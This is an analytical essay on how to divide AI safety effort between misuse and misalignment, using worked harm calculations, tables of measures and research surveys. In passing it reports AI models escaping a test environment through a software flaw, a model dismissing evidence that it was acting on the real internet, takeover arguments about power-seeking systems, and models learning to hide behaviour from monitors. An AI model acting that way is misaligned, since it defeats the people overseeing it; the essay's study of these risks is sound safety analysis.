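Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In a mistake, unlike in misalignment, the system causes the harm without knowing it, as in the power-grid example.

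Under that rule, the category of the Mythos 5 incident depends on what the model "knew". Anthropic's first explanation, that the model mistook the real internet for a simulation, would make the incident a mistake. Its second, that the model dismissed clear evidence to the contrary, points to misalignment. The difference matters because better information should correct a mistake, but in the reruns it changed little until it was impossible to dispute. Counting every unintended action as misalignment avoids the need to establish what a system knew, but it groups honest errors with reckless attacks.

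Structural risks come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems affect one another, and changing any one of them wouldn't prevent the harm. Suppose twenty banks each use an agent that sells shares when prices fall. One agent would do no damage, but when prices dip, all twenty sell, prices fall further, and the agents sell again until the market crashes. No banker meant to cause a crash, and every agent followed its instructions correctly.

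Examining the users' intent, the agents' propensity to disobey, or each agent separately would not reveal this danger. A bank that reprogrammed its own agent would give up an advantage while the other nineteen kept selling, so the remedy would have to be a rule that applied to all the banks, such as a temporary halt to trading when prices fall too fast. The same checks would also fail to reveal the danger when AI companies weaken their safeguards to keep up with one another.

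## Where should safety effort go?

A share of past harm doesn't show where to spend the next dollar. For that, planners need to know how much harm each further unit of effort would avert. In the fraud example, criminals with AI make 300 attempts a year, 4% succeed, and each success does 100 units of harm, for a total of 1,200 units. The Shapley rule gave the higher success rate 750 of the 1,000 units that AI added, and the extra attempts 250. That might suggest spending three times as much on lowering the success rate. But halving either number averts the same amount:

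half as many attempts: 150 × 0.04 × 100 = 600 units left

half the success rate: 300 × 0.02 × 100 = 600 units left

both: 150 × 0.02 × 100 = 300 units left

Doing both averts 900 units, not 1,200, because whichever comes later has only 600 units left to halve.

The choice between them therefore depends on cost and feasibility. Suppose banks could halve the success rate with $10 million of better payment checks, and police could halve the attempts for $30 million. The checks would avert 60 units per million dollars, and the policing would avert 20. Once the checks were in place, the policing would avert only 10 units per million dollars, and some other project might avert more.

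*Defense in depth*, an online encyclopedia entry on protecting humanity from extinction, states that when the total risk is the product of several factors, halving any one factor halves the total. This holds whether the factor falls from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. Planners should therefore compare the proportional cut that a dollar buys in each factor. A factor's size matters only if it affects how much that cut costs.

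Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, criticise the usual threat formula for leaving out this information. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* shows how much difference the information can make. In the decade after September 2001, the United States spent over a trillion additional dollars on domestic security. Even on assumptions that favoured the spending, it would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year to justify its cost.

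This kind of test is less useful for catastrophes. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, an epidemic that kills a million people costs $10 trillion. A $10 million project would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such an epidemic by one in a million. Many projects might lower the chance by that much, but nobody could measure whether they had.

Now suppose that misaligned systems with well-meaning users do another 400 units of harm a year, which brings the total to 1,600. Some measures reduce only one kind of harm:

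| Measure | Misuse harm left | Misalignment harm left | Total averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing halves criminals' attempts | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Alignment research halves the systems' propensity | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |
| Limits on capability or access cut both harms by a quarter | 900 | 300 | 400 |
| Alignment research halves propensity but raises fraudsters' success rate to 4.5% | 1,350 | 200 | 50 |

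Policing doesn't reduce the 400 units because there is no criminal to deter. The last row shows the trade-off between alignment and misuse that worries Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. If the fraudsters' success rate rose above about 4.7%, the alignment project would do more harm than good. Policing and alignment research don't overlap, though, so together they avert the full 800 units.

### What each measure acts on

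| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | Lower chance of success, less damage, perhaps fewer attempts | Fewer harmful actions within the system's ability |
| Access rules | Fewer attempts with the tool | Fewer occasions for harm, if the rules also limit what agents can reach |
| Refusals | Lower chance of success | Little, if the system ignores its own rules |
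| Monitoring | Lower chance of success, and fewer attempts if users fear discovery | Lower chance that a harmful action succeeds |
| Deterrence and policing | Fewer attempts | None directly, though fines may make developers more careful |
| DNA synthesis screening and software patching | Lower chance of success, with or without AI | Lower chance of success |
| Alignment research | Can go either way | Lower propensity |

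*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) arranges measures against misuse along a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires the necessary capabilities (not only AI), the misuse does harm, and society responds. Governments and companies can intervene at each stage.

Anderljung and Hazell discuss a 2021 case in which two researchers reversed the settings of a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so restricting access to one version would not have stopped someone determined to copy it. But the molecules can't poison anyone until someone makes them, so Anderljung and Hazell think checks on chemical suppliers probably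 matter even more here than limits on the AI.

*Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a later version of the paper, gives DNA synthesis screening as a similar example. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. Like DNA screening, software patches work whether or not an attacker has AI, and they also protect against misaligned systems. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a software flaw, and patching it would have closed that route whatever the models were trying to do.

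Measures inside the model work at different stages. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* points out that a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data only before training. Monitoring lets the developer limit a user's access after an early attempt, but it can't undo an attempt that has already succeeded. It therefore works better against fraud that a criminal has to repeat than against a weapon he needs to build only once.

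The law can also change the success rate. Anderljung and Hazell mention American rules that limit cardholders' losses from credit card fraud. Banks bear most of the loss, which gives them a reason to invest in security. Making AI developers or hosting companies pay for some of the harm from misuse might have a similar effect. However, a bank can usually recognise a fraudulent payment more easily than a developer can recognise a fraudulent request.

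UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* separates two aims for misaligned systems. One is to stop systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The other is to design systems that don't try, which lowers propensity. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also plan to make the environments AI acts in harder to exploit, and they favour methods likely to be useful soon. They left out some of the more theoretical work, such as research on how trained systems generalise to new situations, because they were not yet confident that it would help.

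A safety measure's value also depends on how long it keeps working. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes keeping up with the most advanced AI from controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Reproducing a given ability gets cheaper over time, even as training the most advanced model gets more expensive. A rule meant to keep that ability from everyone indefinitely would have to cover a growing number of people and ordinary computers each year, while achieving less.

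Toner would use the delay before an ability spreads, the "adaptation buffer", to patch software, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. On this view, access limits and defences work better together, because a defence that takes two years to build comes too late without the delay that access limits provide. Toner doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

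### When does preventing misuse cost too much?

Nearly every measure against misuse also gets in the way of legitimate users. A security engineer and a burglar may both ask how to break into a network, and the developer often can't tell which is which. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and propose judging a measure by the product of two ratios:

harm averted ÷ legitimate value lost = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

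The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage of that harm a measure removes, divided by the percentage of legitimate value it removes. (One sentence in the paper inverts this fraction, but the paper's formula and argument require the version given here.) If the product of the two ratios is above one, the measure removes more harm than legitimate value.

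Suppose a model answers a million legitimate requests worth $1 each and a thousand harmful ones that each do $200 of damage. The Value Ratio is 0.2, so the model does five times as much good as harm.

| Measure | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Harm averted | Value lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise filter | 90% | 1% | $180,000 | $10,000 | 18 |
| Crude filter | 50% | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 0.5 |
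| Withdrawing the model | 100% | 100% | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.2 |

If half of the blocked criminals get the same help from an open model, the precise filter averts only $90,000 and its product falls to 9, but the filter is still clearly worth having. So easy substitution is a weaker argument against cheap, precise measures than against expensive or crude ones.

Anderljung and Hazell expect measures late in the chain to be better targeted because more is known by then about what someone has done, which is one reason police mostly deal with crimes after they happen. They think restrictions on capability are justified mainly when later measures don't work well enough, the harm is very large, or the restriction can be precise. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions, since they are hard to defend against and nobody wants to rely on punishing their use afterwards.

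A restriction can also help later measures without blocking anyone. A developer might put an invisible mark in the images its model makes, so that websites can recognise them and police can trace them. It can also look at a pattern of requests over time, which is more reliable than judging each request alone.

The product isn't enough to decide which measure to fund first, because it leaves out what the measure costs to build, and a high ratio may come from a very small benefit. A filter that averts $18 of harm and costs users $1 has the same product as the precise filter above. To choose between projects, planners should subtract the lost value from the harm averted and divide the result by the project's cost. Preventing misuse can also have benefits missing from the example. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in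 blocking it, which would make email much less useful to everyone.

### Misuse, misalignment or both?

One argument for putting misuse first is that criminals are already using AI to harm people. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an online essay, predicts that people will be able to do serious harm with AI well before AI is advanced enough to do such harm through misalignment. Someone who deliberately uses a system for harm doesn't need it to be smarter than any human. Work on misuse also gives quicker feedback. A bank that introduces a new check can see within months whether fraud has fallen, and try something else if it hasn't.

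The prediction about timing looks weaker after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not require a superhuman system. But the known incidents of misalignment did limited damage, while criminals already seem to be using AI for large thefts, as in the Seoul case. On the evidence of harm so far, there is a good case for giving misuse a large share of safety effort.

The case for putting misalignment first rests on what future AI systems might do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set out a common version of it. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek both, and might take control from humanity to get them. Prison could not deter such a system, and people might not get a second chance to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, takes this view furthest. *AI Alignment Is Neither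 Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the institute as wanting AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment.

How convincing this is depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose misuse and misalignment each have an independent 10% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving both is 81%. Halving either risk raises it to 85.5%, so neither deserves priority unless it is easier to reduce. If misalignment instead has a 90% chance, the chance of surviving both is only 9%. Halving the misuse risk raises that to 9.5%, while halving the misalignment risk raises it to 49.5%. Someone who believes the 90% figure is right to put misalignment first, but no experiment so far comes close to establishing that figure.

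The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar disagreement about AI's future. People who see AI as a powerful but normal technology worry mostly about who gets it and how institutions use it, while those who expect autonomous, superhuman systems worry more about losing control. Better accounting of past harm won't resolve this disagreement, because the two groups forecast different futures.

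Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think both risks are severe. A perfectly obedient superhuman system could give a few people unprecedented power over everyone else, so aligning AI might replace one catastrophe with another. They think some kinds of systems could avoid this, such as those whose goals are clearly limited in time and scope, or those aligned with the interests of everyone they affect and not only their owners. They also recommend work on robustness, on controlling systems that may be misaligned, and especially on good governance.

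Großmann objects to treating alignment as a problem that researchers could solve once and for all. People disagree about what they want from AI, and their wishes change, partly because of AI. For sufficiently general systems, no procedure can prove in every case that the system will behave. Systems that behave well individually can also cause harm together. These are good reasons not to make alignment the only defence. They matter less for deciding where to put additional effort, because research that halves a system's propensity averts 200 units in the example above even if nobody can prove that the system is safe. Großmann accepts that alignment is still useful for reducing risk.

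A third group of researchers would start with work that helps against both dangers. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) came closer than most to asking what additional effort would achieve. They asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They then multiplied the two average ratings for each area.

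| Research area | Importance | Progress from $10 million | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
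| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

The list includes work on misuse, misalignment and both. Only three or four people rated most of these areas, though nine rated monitoring, so the order means little. Most of the people invited had written research in the areas on the list, and specialists may overrate their own subject. The product also isn't an estimate of the harm $10 million would avert, because people rated importance assuming complete success, while the question about money was only about measurable progress.

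Richard Ngo's argument for a single category of threats also supports safety work that addresses both risks. The organisers of an international meeting in May 2026 did not choose between the two dangers. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated the previous year's priorities to account for both autonomous agents and growing misuse.

Shared work isn't always the best choice. Suppose a specialised project could cut either misuse or misalignment by 30%, while a shared project at the same price would cut both by 15%. If misuse accounts for 1,200 units of harm and misalignment for 400, the shared project averts 240 units and the project aimed at misuse averts 360. If nobody knew which danger was larger, choosing a specialised project at random would also avert 240 units on average. The shared project averts more than a random choice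 only if it is more than half as effective against each danger as a specialised one.

Monitoring might meet that standard, since the same system can watch for hostile users and reckless agents. But Großmann cites evidence that training a model against a monitor can teach the model to hide its behaviour, and proofs that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Those proofs concern the worst case, and an imperfect monitor can still prevent a lot of harm. But the proofs do suggest that a developer shouldn't count one monitor as two independent defences, because the same blind spot could make it miss both dangers.

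### How researchers divide their effort now

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how safety research is split between misuse and misalignment. The best available counts sort research by method or topic. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used AI models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to show that safety research neglects harm to Black people. It found that safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

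Over the six years there were 2,182 safety papers. The largest topics were interpretability, the study of how a model works internally (35%), red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (19%), and alignment training (18%). The following grouping by danger is a rough one and not Silva's:

| Main danger | Topics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Red-teaming, resistance to attack, safeguards, biological risk | 674 | 31% |
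| Misalignment | Interpretability, supervising systems on tasks people can't easily check, theory of agents, scheming, control, models trained to misbehave for study | 930 | 43% |
| Both | Alignment training | 398 | 18% |
| Unclear | Everything else | 180 | 8% |

Misalignment's apparent lead over misuse comes mostly from interpretability. If interpretability counts as shared work, misalignment falls to 169 papers, or 8%, and misuse is well ahead. So these figures don't support the claim that either danger gets too much attention.

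Silva also found only 28 papers on control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, but conferences are a poor place to look for some of this work. Three organisations that mainly test models, for example, often publish their results as reports, and they account for 100 of the 645 technical jobs listed in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. That analysis estimates that AI safety organisations have about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Readers objected that the estimate leaves out many academics, and its author confirmed that the technical categories mix misuse with misalignment.

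*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts 177 papers on benchmarks and test environments, 150 on risk assessments and audits, 131 on training models to resist attacks, and 22 on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Most of these methods could help against either kind of risk.

Counts of published papers may also understate work on misuse. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) sorts 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches, and notes that companies may have good reason to keep some security research secret from attackers. Police forces, banks and public health agencies also work against misuse, but these counts leave them out. A funder who compared only research papers could conclude that misuse was neglected when much of the work was happening elsewhere.

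### Which findings should move effort?

Evidence that AI greatly helps criminals, and that they have no good substitute, would favour limits on access. In the fraud example, withholding the AI would avert 900 units even if fraudsters still made 300 attempts. If 90% of them could switch to an equally good open model, the same restriction would avert only 90. In that case, effort should move towards bank checks, patches and policing, which work whichever model the criminal uses.

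The best response to a rise in attempts could depend on its cause. If people join in because the fraud has become easy, lowering the success rate will also discourage them, which strengthens the case for withholding the AI. If the same few criminals are running more agents, arresting some of them may achieve little, and it would be more useful to limit how much each account can do and build defences that can handle many attacks at once. If the newcomers overestimate their chances, publicising arrests and failures might deter them cheaply.

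If propensity rises with capability, that would be a strong reason to move effort towards alignment and control. If the next generation of systems has twice as many occasions to do harm and is twice as likely to take each one, the 400 units from misalignment become 1,600, more than the total from misuse. If propensity falls but systems become much more likely to succeed when they misbehave, containing them may be more urgent than improving their training further.

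Such findings are valuable only if they can change a decision. Suppose a government has enough money to withhold a model or strengthen defences, but not both. Strengthening defences would certainly avert 400 units of harm. Withholding the model would avert 810 if few criminals can switch and 90 if most can, and the two cases seem equally likely. Without more evidence, withholding is slightly better, averting 450 units on average. If a study showed which case was true, the government could withhold the model when few can switch and strengthen defences when most can, averting 605 units on average. The study would therefore be worth up to 155 units of averted harm. If defences averted 900 units, the study would have no value for this decision, because defences would be better in both cases.

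The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive before the risk is locked in, and whether anyone can produce it sooner. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems on which experts lack a scientific consensus from those where they agree but organisations fail to act. More research would do little for the second kind, such as when a hospital knows it should patch its servers but hasn't.

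### Does uncertainty justify a mixture?

Uncertainty about which danger is greater isn't enough reason for funders to divide their money among several measures. In the example of the government's choice, if the benefits were proportional to the spending, putting half the money into each measure would avert 425 units on average, compared with 450 from putting everything into withholding. A government that wanted the best average result would therefore spend everything on withholding. One that mainly wanted to avoid a bad result would spend everything on defences and be sure of averting 400.

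If returns diminish, splitting the money can be better than spending it all on one measure. Suppose the first half of the money achieves 70% of what the whole would. Splitting it then averts about 520 units on average, allowing for overlap between the two measures, which is more than either would avert alone. The assumption is often reasonable, because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. A mixture can be right even if one danger is clearly larger. In the example with 1,600 units, suppose that each halving of either risk costs the same. The first two halvings should go to misuse, averting 600 and 300 units, but the third should go to misalignment, where it averts 200 instead of 150.

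Another reason to spread safety effort is that attackers adapt. Brown and Cox recommend diversifying and hedging defences, much as investors do with money. They also warn that a forecast of where attackers will strike can become wrong if the attackers learn of it and strike elsewhere. If a government announced that it was relying entirely on chatbot refusals, criminals would know to download an open model instead. This argument applies less clearly to misaligned systems, although a system that had learned how its monitors worked might also look for gaps in them.

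Some measures do very little until they are nearly complete. If only half of DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can buy from the other half, so going from half to full coverage could much more than double the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues found eight research areas that specialists considered very important but unlikely to progress with $10 million over two years, including secure hardware and a deep understanding of how models reason. Spreading money evenly could leave all eight with too little funding to be useful.

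The case for a mixture is therefore stronger for the world as a whole than for each organisation. A police force has no reason to take up alignment research, and an alignment laboratory would probably be bad at catching fraudsters. A funder choosing where to add money should look for neglected work that would avert the most harm per dollar, even if that means supporting only one thing.
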